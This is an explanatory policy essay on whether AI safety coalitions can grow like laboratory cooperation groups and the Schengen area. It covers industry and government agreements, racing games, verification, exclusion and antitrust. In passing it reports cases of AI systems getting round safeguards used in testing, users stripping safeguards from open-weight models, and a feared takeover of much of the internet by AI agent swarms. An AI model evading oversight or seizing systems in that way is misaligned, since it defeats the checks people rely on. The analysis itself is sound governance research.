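Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, questions whether admitting more members has to make an agreement shallower. He argues that this conclusion assumes all members must adopt the same policy. If an agreement can set a different policy for each member, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without lowering what the others do, so there is less need to delay its admission.

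Separate targets work well when contributions add up. If two countries are willing to cut pollution by 40 units each and a third by 10, an agreement with separate targets achieves a cut of 90 units. Holding everyone to the least willing country's target would achieve 30. But in a weakest-link problem, separate targets don't solve much, because everyone's benefit depends on the country that cuts only 10, whatever the other two have promised. Gilligan's reply is therefore weakest in the kind of situation Weber studied.

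### A test at Europe's borders

The Schengen area, the group of European countries that have abolished passport checks at the borders between them, is a case for examining both arguments. It also has something close to a weakest-link problem, because a person who enters through a poorly guarded outer border can usually travel on to any other member without another check.

In the 1980s, the ten members of the European Community could not agree to end border checks, with Britain among the opponents. In 1985, France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to end checks among themselves, outside the Community's framework. They took ten years to put the agreement into practice, and by then Spain and Portugal were ready to take part. The area then grew as follows.

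| Years | Countries that joined | Total members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | The five founders, Spain, Portugal | 7 |
| 1997–2000 | Italy, Austria, Greece | 10 |
| 2001 | Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden | 15 |
| 2007 | Nine countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe | 24 |
| 2008–2011 | Switzerland, Liechtenstein | 26 |
| 2023–2025 | Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania | 29 |

This history fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument quite well. A willing core agreed on something that the full Community had not been able to accept, and later entrants had to adopt the existing rules rather than negotiate new ones. They also had to pass an inspection of their border controls and win the approval of every existing member. But we cannot tell from one case what would have happened otherwise. The countries that joined later may have changed their minds for reasons of their own, and joining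 the European Union came to include a commitment to enter the Schengen area eventually.

Gilligan's flexibility also mattered, mostly in deciding who took part. When the Schengen rules became part of EU law in 1999, Britain and Ireland received opt-outs, so they did not have to block the others or join against their wishes. Schengen members could not choose an easier standard for the outer border, because a gap in one country's controls would affect all of them.

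The Schengen area did not follow the gradual growth that worked in Weber's experiment. Nine countries joined at once in 2007, which raised the membership by 60 percent, and the area survived. Inspections may have made the newcomers easier to trust, and governments had years to prepare and talk. The most severe strain came in 2015, when more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe. Most of them landed in Greece, which had been a member for 15 years. The strain came from a sudden increase in pressure on an established member. Weber's experiment did not include this risk, because effort cost every player the same in every round.

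Several countries responded by restoring checks at their own borders, which the rules allow temporarily. Like players who cut a link in Riedl and colleagues' experiment, they gave up some benefits of membership to protect themselves from a weak point elsewhere. The area survived, but it has recovered more slowly than groups did in the laboratory. Some members have repeatedly renewed checks that were meant to be temporary, and Germany extended its checks to all its land borders in 2024.

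Existing members also became more cautious about admitting others. Each member had a veto, which protected the founders' standards but also let a single government keep out countries that had met them. Bulgaria and Romania had completed their inspections by 2011, but objections from a few governments delayed their full entry into the Schengen area until 2025.

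## How have AI safety coalitions grown so far?

Three of the four main AI safety coalitions began with ten or more members, and none of the three has grown much since. The fourth, the Frontier Model Forum, began with four companies and now has six. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The table also includes a declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris in November 2026.

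| Coalition | Start | First members | Latest published membership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | 4 companies | 6 companies |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies | 20 companies |
| Network of government AI institutes | November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | The same ten |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | 26 companies | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter |
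| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies | The same 18 |

### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* lists no announcements of members joining or leaving since then.

The Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, opened membership to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models and showed a strong commitment to their safety. It defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that would admit only a company about to surpass every existing model. The Forum's *Our mission* now uses a looser definition, under which a model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum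 chose this wording to make room for more companies, but it still has only six members.

The safety conditions, by contrast, have become more specific. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
- show that it has a process for reviewing the safety of its models, and that this process can delay or suspend a release
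- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties
- commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and helping to pay for its safety work for at least three years

Most of these conditions concern a company's procedures, and none sets a level of risk at which a member must hold back a model.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum also signed an agreement on sharing information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers threats from attackers, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's *Progress Update* describes it as enabling members to share information.

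The Forum publishes advice on subjects such as testing and security. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that the channel members use to warn each other is private, so outsiders cannot see who warned the others about what. The published entry conditions include no procedure for suspending or expelling members. The operating board, on which members' representatives sit, would probably make any such decision. Members' fees also fund the Forum.

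### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments began with a much larger group. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments. The UK government called this a world first because the companies came from the United States, China and the Middle East, among other places. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

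Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that each company promised to publish a framework for measuring its models' risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise is demanding as written, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

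A company could join by agreeing to the text. Four more companies, including the chip maker Nvidia, had done so by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its list. The government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records no other change, so the commitments stayed equally strict as the group grew. Outsiders can read whatever frameworks the companies publish. No organisation runs the commitments, so nobody is responsible for suspending a company that breaks them.

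### The network of government institutes

At the same summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to create an international network for the science of AI safety, as Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) reported. It would connect the institutes that several governments were setting up to test advanced AI. The network started that November with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the plan in Seoul but did not become individual members, while Kenya joined despite not being part of the Seoul agreement.

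The AI Security Institute (2026), the network's British member, still lists the same ten members. Nobody has joined or left, so we haven't yet seen how the network would admit or expel a member.

Its stated purpose has changed, however. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. Britain also became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

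Members now focus on better ways to test AI models. They compare methods and publish what they agree on, but they have not promised one another to require any test or restrict any model. The American institute's parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote in February that the institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. The network's membership has not changed, but its commitments have, if anything, become looser.

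### The EU code of practice

The EU's code is the only one of the four backed by a law. The AI Act places duties on every company that provides general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not it signs the code. Independent experts wrote the code as one way for companies to meet those duties, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

Any provider can sign the code by sending in a form. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

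The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. They must give their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where that would help assess or reduce the risks.

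Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission now lists 21, plus xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only the safety chapter. So at least four early signatories have dropped off the list, and the Commission gives no reasons with it. The largest developers that signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all remain on the list.

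Meta declined to sign. The US administration criticised the code too, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to join.

The AI Office chairs a task force of the signatories. It first met at the end of January 2026 to coordinate guidance and research, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*. The Commission's description of the code includes no procedure for removing a signatory. A company that left would still be subject to the AI Act and would have to prove its compliance in some other way, as xAI must already do for transparency and copyright.

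### Do companies keep their promises?

Independent assessors have had to rely mainly on what companies disclose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked which companies had published the kind of frontier safety policy promised in Seoul. By December 2025 it had counted twelve, all of them Seoul signatories. On that count, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one ten months after the Paris summit.

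A 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined an older set of eight commitments to the US government. Seven companies made them in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and used it to score each company's publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

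The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The scores may be low partly because companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published a broader assessment. A panel of outside experts graded eight developers in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments, got grades in the D range, as did the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed. The grades measure safety practices in general, so they don't show whether a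 company kept a particular promise, but they do suggest that signing alone is weak evidence of how careful a company is.

None of these assessments covers the Forum's entry conditions or measures compliance with the EU code.

### New efforts in late 2026

Governments and companies began several new efforts in the autumn of 2026. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards used in testing. The leaders asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States and China did not take part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe,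 Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. Its signatories, listed in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), were:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn

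Only five of the 16 companies that made the original Seoul commitments signed in Paris. Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI did not.

In some ways the declaration is stricter on developers than the Seoul commitments were. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so others can compare them, and to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight.

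In other ways it is less demanding. It does not repeat the Seoul promise to abandon a model whose risks a company cannot control, and developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It has no entry test and no procedure for removing a signatory.

Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a smaller and possibly stricter group. OpenAI said on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

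Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing AI models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. FINRA can fine and expel its members, so a close copy would be the first of these coalitions with a clear power to exclude.

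The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

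The working group has not settled the membership rules. It does not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release open models.

### Who is still outside?

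The next table shows which of the company agreements some important developers have joined.

| Developer | Forum | Seoul commitments | EU code | Paris Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
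| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No | No |

China is the most important government outside these coalitions. It does not belong to the network of institutes or to either of the two groups that formed in late 2026. The United States belongs only to the network.

The developers that have joined none of the agreements are not far behind. The Chinese company Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the benchmark scores of the best public closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Moonshot would therefore probably pass the capability part of the Forum's entry test, which compares an applicant's model with those that have been in wide use for a year.

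The gap between open and closed models only roughly matches the gap between outsiders and members, because some members release open-weight models. Amazon belongs to three of the agreements in the table, and its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed the closed ones by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments.

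Open weights also make some promises harder to keep. A developer can stop running its own copy of a model, but it cannot recall copies others have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. In the Paris Declaration, developers acknowledge the risk of such tampering and the importance of addressing it. They promise to maintain a way to shut models down, but only for operations within their control.

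## Can AI safety coalitions be expanded in the same way?

AI safety coalitions can currently be expanded in the same way only partly. Five conditions helped laboratory groups grow large without a drop in effort: a core that had already succeeded, a record everyone could see, slow entry, a benefit from size, and a lasting power to exclude. No single experiment had all five. The table compares these conditions with those in AI coalitions in December 2026. None of the weakest-link experiments involved AI developers, so the last column and much of the third are inferences.

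| Condition | In the laboratory | In AI coalitions now | What could create it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful core | Most of Weber's pairs reached 7 before anyone joined | No coalition has shown that all its members meet a demanding standard | Two or three developers pass the same inspections several times before admitting others |
| Visible record | Everyone saw the group minimum | Outsiders can read policies but see little of what companies do | Evaluators inside companies, incident reports, checks on computing power |
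| Slow entry | One newcomer at a time | Most coalitions began large, and the Frontier Model Forum stopped at six | Admission after inspection, with promises that grow in stages |
| Benefit from size | Larger groups paid each member more | Wider membership would reduce shared risks, but outsiders benefit too | Benefits that only members receive |
| Lasting power to exclude | Players or a manager could drop a low member in any round | No coalition has clearly had this power | Access that depends on safety, which a developer can lose and regain |

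### Which game are developers playing?

Growing a group from a trusted core works by convincing each player that the others will try hard. That confidence is enough for cooperation in an assurance game, where a player who is sure of the others wants to match their effort. It can backfire in a prisoner's dilemma, because an AI developer that sees its rivals holding back has a chance to overtake them.

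Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the choice in a way that covers both games. Two companies each either develop AI responsibly or cut corners. Let *a* be what a company gets if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. If *a* is larger than *c*, and *d* is larger than *b*, their condition for cooperating means that a company should be responsible when it thinks the chance that its rival will be is above

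(d − b) ÷ [(d − b) + (a − c)]

For a pair choosing between 7 and 1 in Weber's game, this gives the familiar 0.5. The next table uses invented payoffs of 10 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 4 for *d*, and varies the reward for cutting corners when the rival acts responsibly.

| Reward for exploiting a responsible rival (*c*) | Trust needed in the rival | Game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 33% | Assurance |
| 8 | 50% | Assurance |
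| 9 | 67% | Assurance |
| 12 | No amount is enough | Prisoner's dilemma |

The same two companies can therefore be in either game, depending on how much a lead is worth. Adding members slowly can raise trust, but it doesn't reduce the reward for exploiting others. Liability, regulation and exclusion can reduce that reward.

Askell and colleagues argue that an unchecked race to the bottom on safety has a single equilibrium, in which the companies destroy much or all of what they could have gained by cooperating. They do not claim that developers already face an assurance problem, but they note that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a company that betrays its rivals loses their future cooperation.

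*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when this happens. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance their AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good.

If that risk is low, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is high, they can, and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. If it is in between, both all-out racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria, as in an assurance game.

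The boundaries are easy to interpret if the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose slowing to a safe pace would cost each firm 10 percentage points of yearly profit growth if both firms slowed, and 20 points if it slowed alone. Pacing is then possible if the yearly risk is above roughly 10 percent, and racing remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches roughly 20 percent.

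These figures are high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent in total, not per year. Smaller disasters could also end a firm's profits, and firms that care about the harm to others would slow down at lower risks. But if profits are growing fast and firms care about little else, the prisoner's dilemma describes their situation better.

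Many people describe the competition between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief that AI may need to slow down but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. That would also be true in a stag hunt, where a lone hunter can't risk waiting for the others. The two games differ in how a company would behave if it were sure that its rivals would slow down.

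On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed the idea within nine hours. This leaves the same doubt about which game the companies are in. Companies in an assurance game might well behave like this, because each had been waiting for another to go first. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also endorse a slowdown, since each gains if its rivals slow down.

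*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing does not serve even a country's own interests, because it increases several risks, makes rivals more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than people think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

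Developers may disagree about which game they are in. One that thinks disaster is likely sees an assurance problem, while one that thinks it unlikely sees an advantage in continuing when others stop. Askell and colleagues point out that cautious companies may then be less confident that less cautious ones will cooperate in return. A coalition would probably do best to start with developers that already agree on how large the risks are.

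### Does one careless developer undo everyone's work?

Whether AI safety coalitions can be expanded in the same way depends on the risk. If an AI product simply works badly, the harm falls mainly on its developer and customers. Careful developers don't need a coalition to protect them from that harm, although they may still fear falling behind competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a game of this kind, in which the risk fell on whoever took it. In each round, the unsafe choice earned more points whatever the other player did. Over a whole game, two players who always chose safely could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafely could expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster, so they would have done better to play safe if the chance of disaster was above about 13 percent. Players took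 more risks when they fell behind.

Misuse is much closer to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so nine well-guarded models offer little protection if a tenth model is just as capable but poorly guarded.

Accidents are different again, because each developer adds its own risk to the total. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year if it is careless, and a 0.5 percent chance if it is careful.

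| Careful developers | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 20% |
| 7 of 10 | 12% |
| 9 of 10 | 7% |
| 10 of 10 | 5% |

With these invented figures, nine careful developers greatly reduce the danger even though the tenth is careless. In a strict weakest-link game, their caution would have achieved nothing. A partial coalition may therefore be more useful against accidents than the weakest-link experiments suggest, especially if it includes the most advanced developers, whose accidents could do the most harm. But it can do little to prevent the misuse of a capable model developed outside the coalition.

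### Has any core succeeded yet?

Weber's waiting players could not affect the founding pair, so the pair could reach 7 before inviting others to share the benefits. AI developers outside a coalition can already create risks for its members, however careful those members are, so the founders cannot eliminate shared risks before expanding.

They could still succeed at things that depend on them alone, such as passing inspections or delaying a risky release without losing their customers. Repeated success would give newcomers some reason to expect the same.

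It is not clear that any group of developers has reached that point. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If he is right, even the leading labs are not yet at the equivalent of 7.

New agreements also still start with many members. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be closer to Weber's method, provided the three meet their own standard before asking anyone else to.

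### Can anyone see how careful a developer is?

A developer's safety effort is harder to measure than effort in the laboratory, which was a number on a board. Askell and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement.

A lack of accidents is only weak evidence that a developer's practices are safe. Suppose those practices carry either a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely. The safer practices would produce three years without a serious accident 97 percent of the time, and the riskier ones 86 percent of the time. After three such years, the observer should be only 53 percent confident that the developer is the safer kind. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but each new model may be more dangerous than the last.

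Huamani and Chan (2026) interviewed Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time without crashing. This works for airlines partly because they make so many flights that a clean record is evidence of safety. AI developers release only a few major models a year, so a clean record is weaker evidence for them.

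*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. The evaluators can tell outsiders whether a company followed its procedures, but they can't be sure that the procedures are good enough.

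Embedded evaluators could also make it harder to race in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gains more by breaking a pacing agreement if its rival takes longer to notice. If the safe pace is half of full speed and progress stays hidden for six months, the firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing can break down if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see embedded evaluators as a way to make pacing easier to sustain. Evaluators would assure each firm that it would catch a cheating rival quickly, which is a different benefit from the one in Weber's experiment, where the record reassured newcomers.

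Incident reports are useful because near misses are more common than disasters. But a company that looks hard for problems and reports them honestly may appear more dangerous than one that does neither. A coalition could reduce this problem by having the same outside team count incidents at every member.

It is easier to check how much computing power a developer uses. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting work on superintelligence, propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their plan would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 such chips cost about $500,000.

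A count of computing operations is similar to the number on the board in Weber's experiment, but it measures how much developers hold back rather than how careful they are. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computing power, so the plan would restrict some research too. Scher and colleagues would check compliance with those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, which would be much less exact than counting operations.

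Rough information about what members do might be good enough for some purposes. In the Amsterdam experiment, managers who saw workers' efforts only imprecisely still kept those efforts high, as long as they could fire people. A discouraging record can also do harm, as in Weber's session 1, where players learned to expect a drop whenever someone joined. Publishing evidence that members keep about half their promises could lead new members to keep only about half of theirs.

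### Is there time to grow slowly?

There are few leading developers, so a coalition could admit them one at a time. If three founders inspected each newcomer for three months before considering the next, the coalition would have nine members after a year and a half.

Admitting members one at a time may be too slow. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could become able to take over much of the internet. He hopes that pacing would gain a year or two for safety work, but one-at-a-time admission could use up most of that time before the coalition was complete. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes an agreement harder to verify, because powerful chips may spread and AI may speed up its own development.

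The experiments suggest some ways to expand a coalition faster. Each "round" could be a monthly inspection rather than a full model release. Developers can also talk to each other, which Weber's players could not. Several developers might be able to join at once, since the Schengen area survived the entry of nine inspected countries at the same time. A coalition could also admit everyone sooner but raise the stakes in steps, from sharing incident reports to common tests and then to limits on training. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, groups did best when the stakes rose gradually, and Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages. No one has tested these methods under time pressure close to what AI developers face.

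### Why would anyone join?

Members of an AI safety coalition have more reason to expand than the founders in Weber's experiments, who had nothing to gain from a newcomer. A careless AI developer is a threat whether or not it joins, so members gain if joining makes it more careful, but lose if they have to weaken their standards to admit it.

An outsider has weaker reasons to join an AI safety coalition than to join a group in the experiments, because it already benefits from the members' caution without bearing the burdens of membership. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and sanctioning those that still refuse. Companies could offer one another warnings about attacks and shared safety research. However, safety information is a poor reward, because withholding a warning can leave an outsider's models easier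 to misuse, which harms everyone.

### What could a coalition withhold?

Access to advanced chips is a stronger lever. A US rule limiting remote access to them took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use certain advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires a licence to supply such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.

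The rule has a different purpose from the exclusion in the experiments. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get round existing export controls. It cites national security as the reason (BIS, 2026). The rule covers a Chinese developer because of where it or its parent company is based, so adopting better safeguards would not exempt the developer.

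In the laboratory, exclusion worked largely because it gave people a reason to improve and a way to rejoin. A chip export rule that worked the same way would offer licences to any developer that passed a safety inspection and withdraw them from any that failed. Governments would have to run it because they control exports, but the United States belongs to few of the existing coalitions.

Exclusion also protected the remaining players in Maastricht, but not in Valencia, where it had little lasting effect on its own. In AI, exclusion would partly protect the remaining developers, because a developer with fewer chips can only train less powerful models, but it can still cause harm with the models it has.

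A developer that is cut off with no way back may also race harder. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, and if so, cutting a developer off could have the same effect. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants. The experiments offer little guidance here, because a player who had lost their partners could not build a rival game.

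Other levers have their own weaknesses:

- **Models:** A company can refuse to serve a customer, but it cannot recall open weights.
- **Markets:** A government can keep unsafe products out of a large market, but a developer can still train and use a model elsewhere.
- **Research:** Members can stop sharing new work, but they cannot take back what others have already learned.

Most of these levers, including export controls, affect only future access, so they weaken as a developer builds up its own chips and knowledge. Such a developer would be much like the Amsterdam workers who lowered their effort once they became permanent. To keep its power to exclude, a coalition therefore needs to control something that developers must keep renewing.

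### Which members should come first?

Recent proposals differ on who belongs in the core. Amodei would start with individual companies accepting evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He says these steps need not happen strictly in order.

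Scher and colleagues would instead start with the United States and China. The two governments would lead an executive council, check each other's compliance and bring in as many other countries as possible. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country, because if only the cautious ones stop, the others will continue. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that bound only the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

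Amodei's order is closer to Weber's, because it begins with those most willing to cooperate. But China may see a coalition of democracies as a rival bloc and have less reason to trust it later. Starting with the United States and China avoids this and covers most of the leading developers at once. However, it requires the two least trusting members to cooperate successfully first, whereas Weber's method leaves the hardest cases until the group has a record of cooperation to show them.

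The record may matter less if both governments come to fear the same disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh also think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, a small core could begin with mutual checks on a few large data centres and then expand, even without much trust.

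### Would competition law allow it?

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

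Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between companies, or at least make them possible. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

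Much of this work may not need an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes for joint safety work. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of competition experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as letters telling companies whether a specific plan looks lawful. One expert doubted that the law lets safety benefits make up for reduced competition at all.

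The parts of a coalition that the experiments favour most may therefore carry different legal risks. Shared tests and incident reports are probably the easiest to defend. An agreement on how fast to develop AI is much harder to defend, and a power to exclude probably is too. One member of the panel warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limits and deciding on exclusion itself.

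### Who should enforce the rules?

Even a lawful coalition might lack the standing to decide how fast everyone else may develop AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic made its proposal while it was winning the race and preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that bank supervisors are effective because they are backed by a government that can impose serious penalties, and that embedded evaluators would lack this backing.

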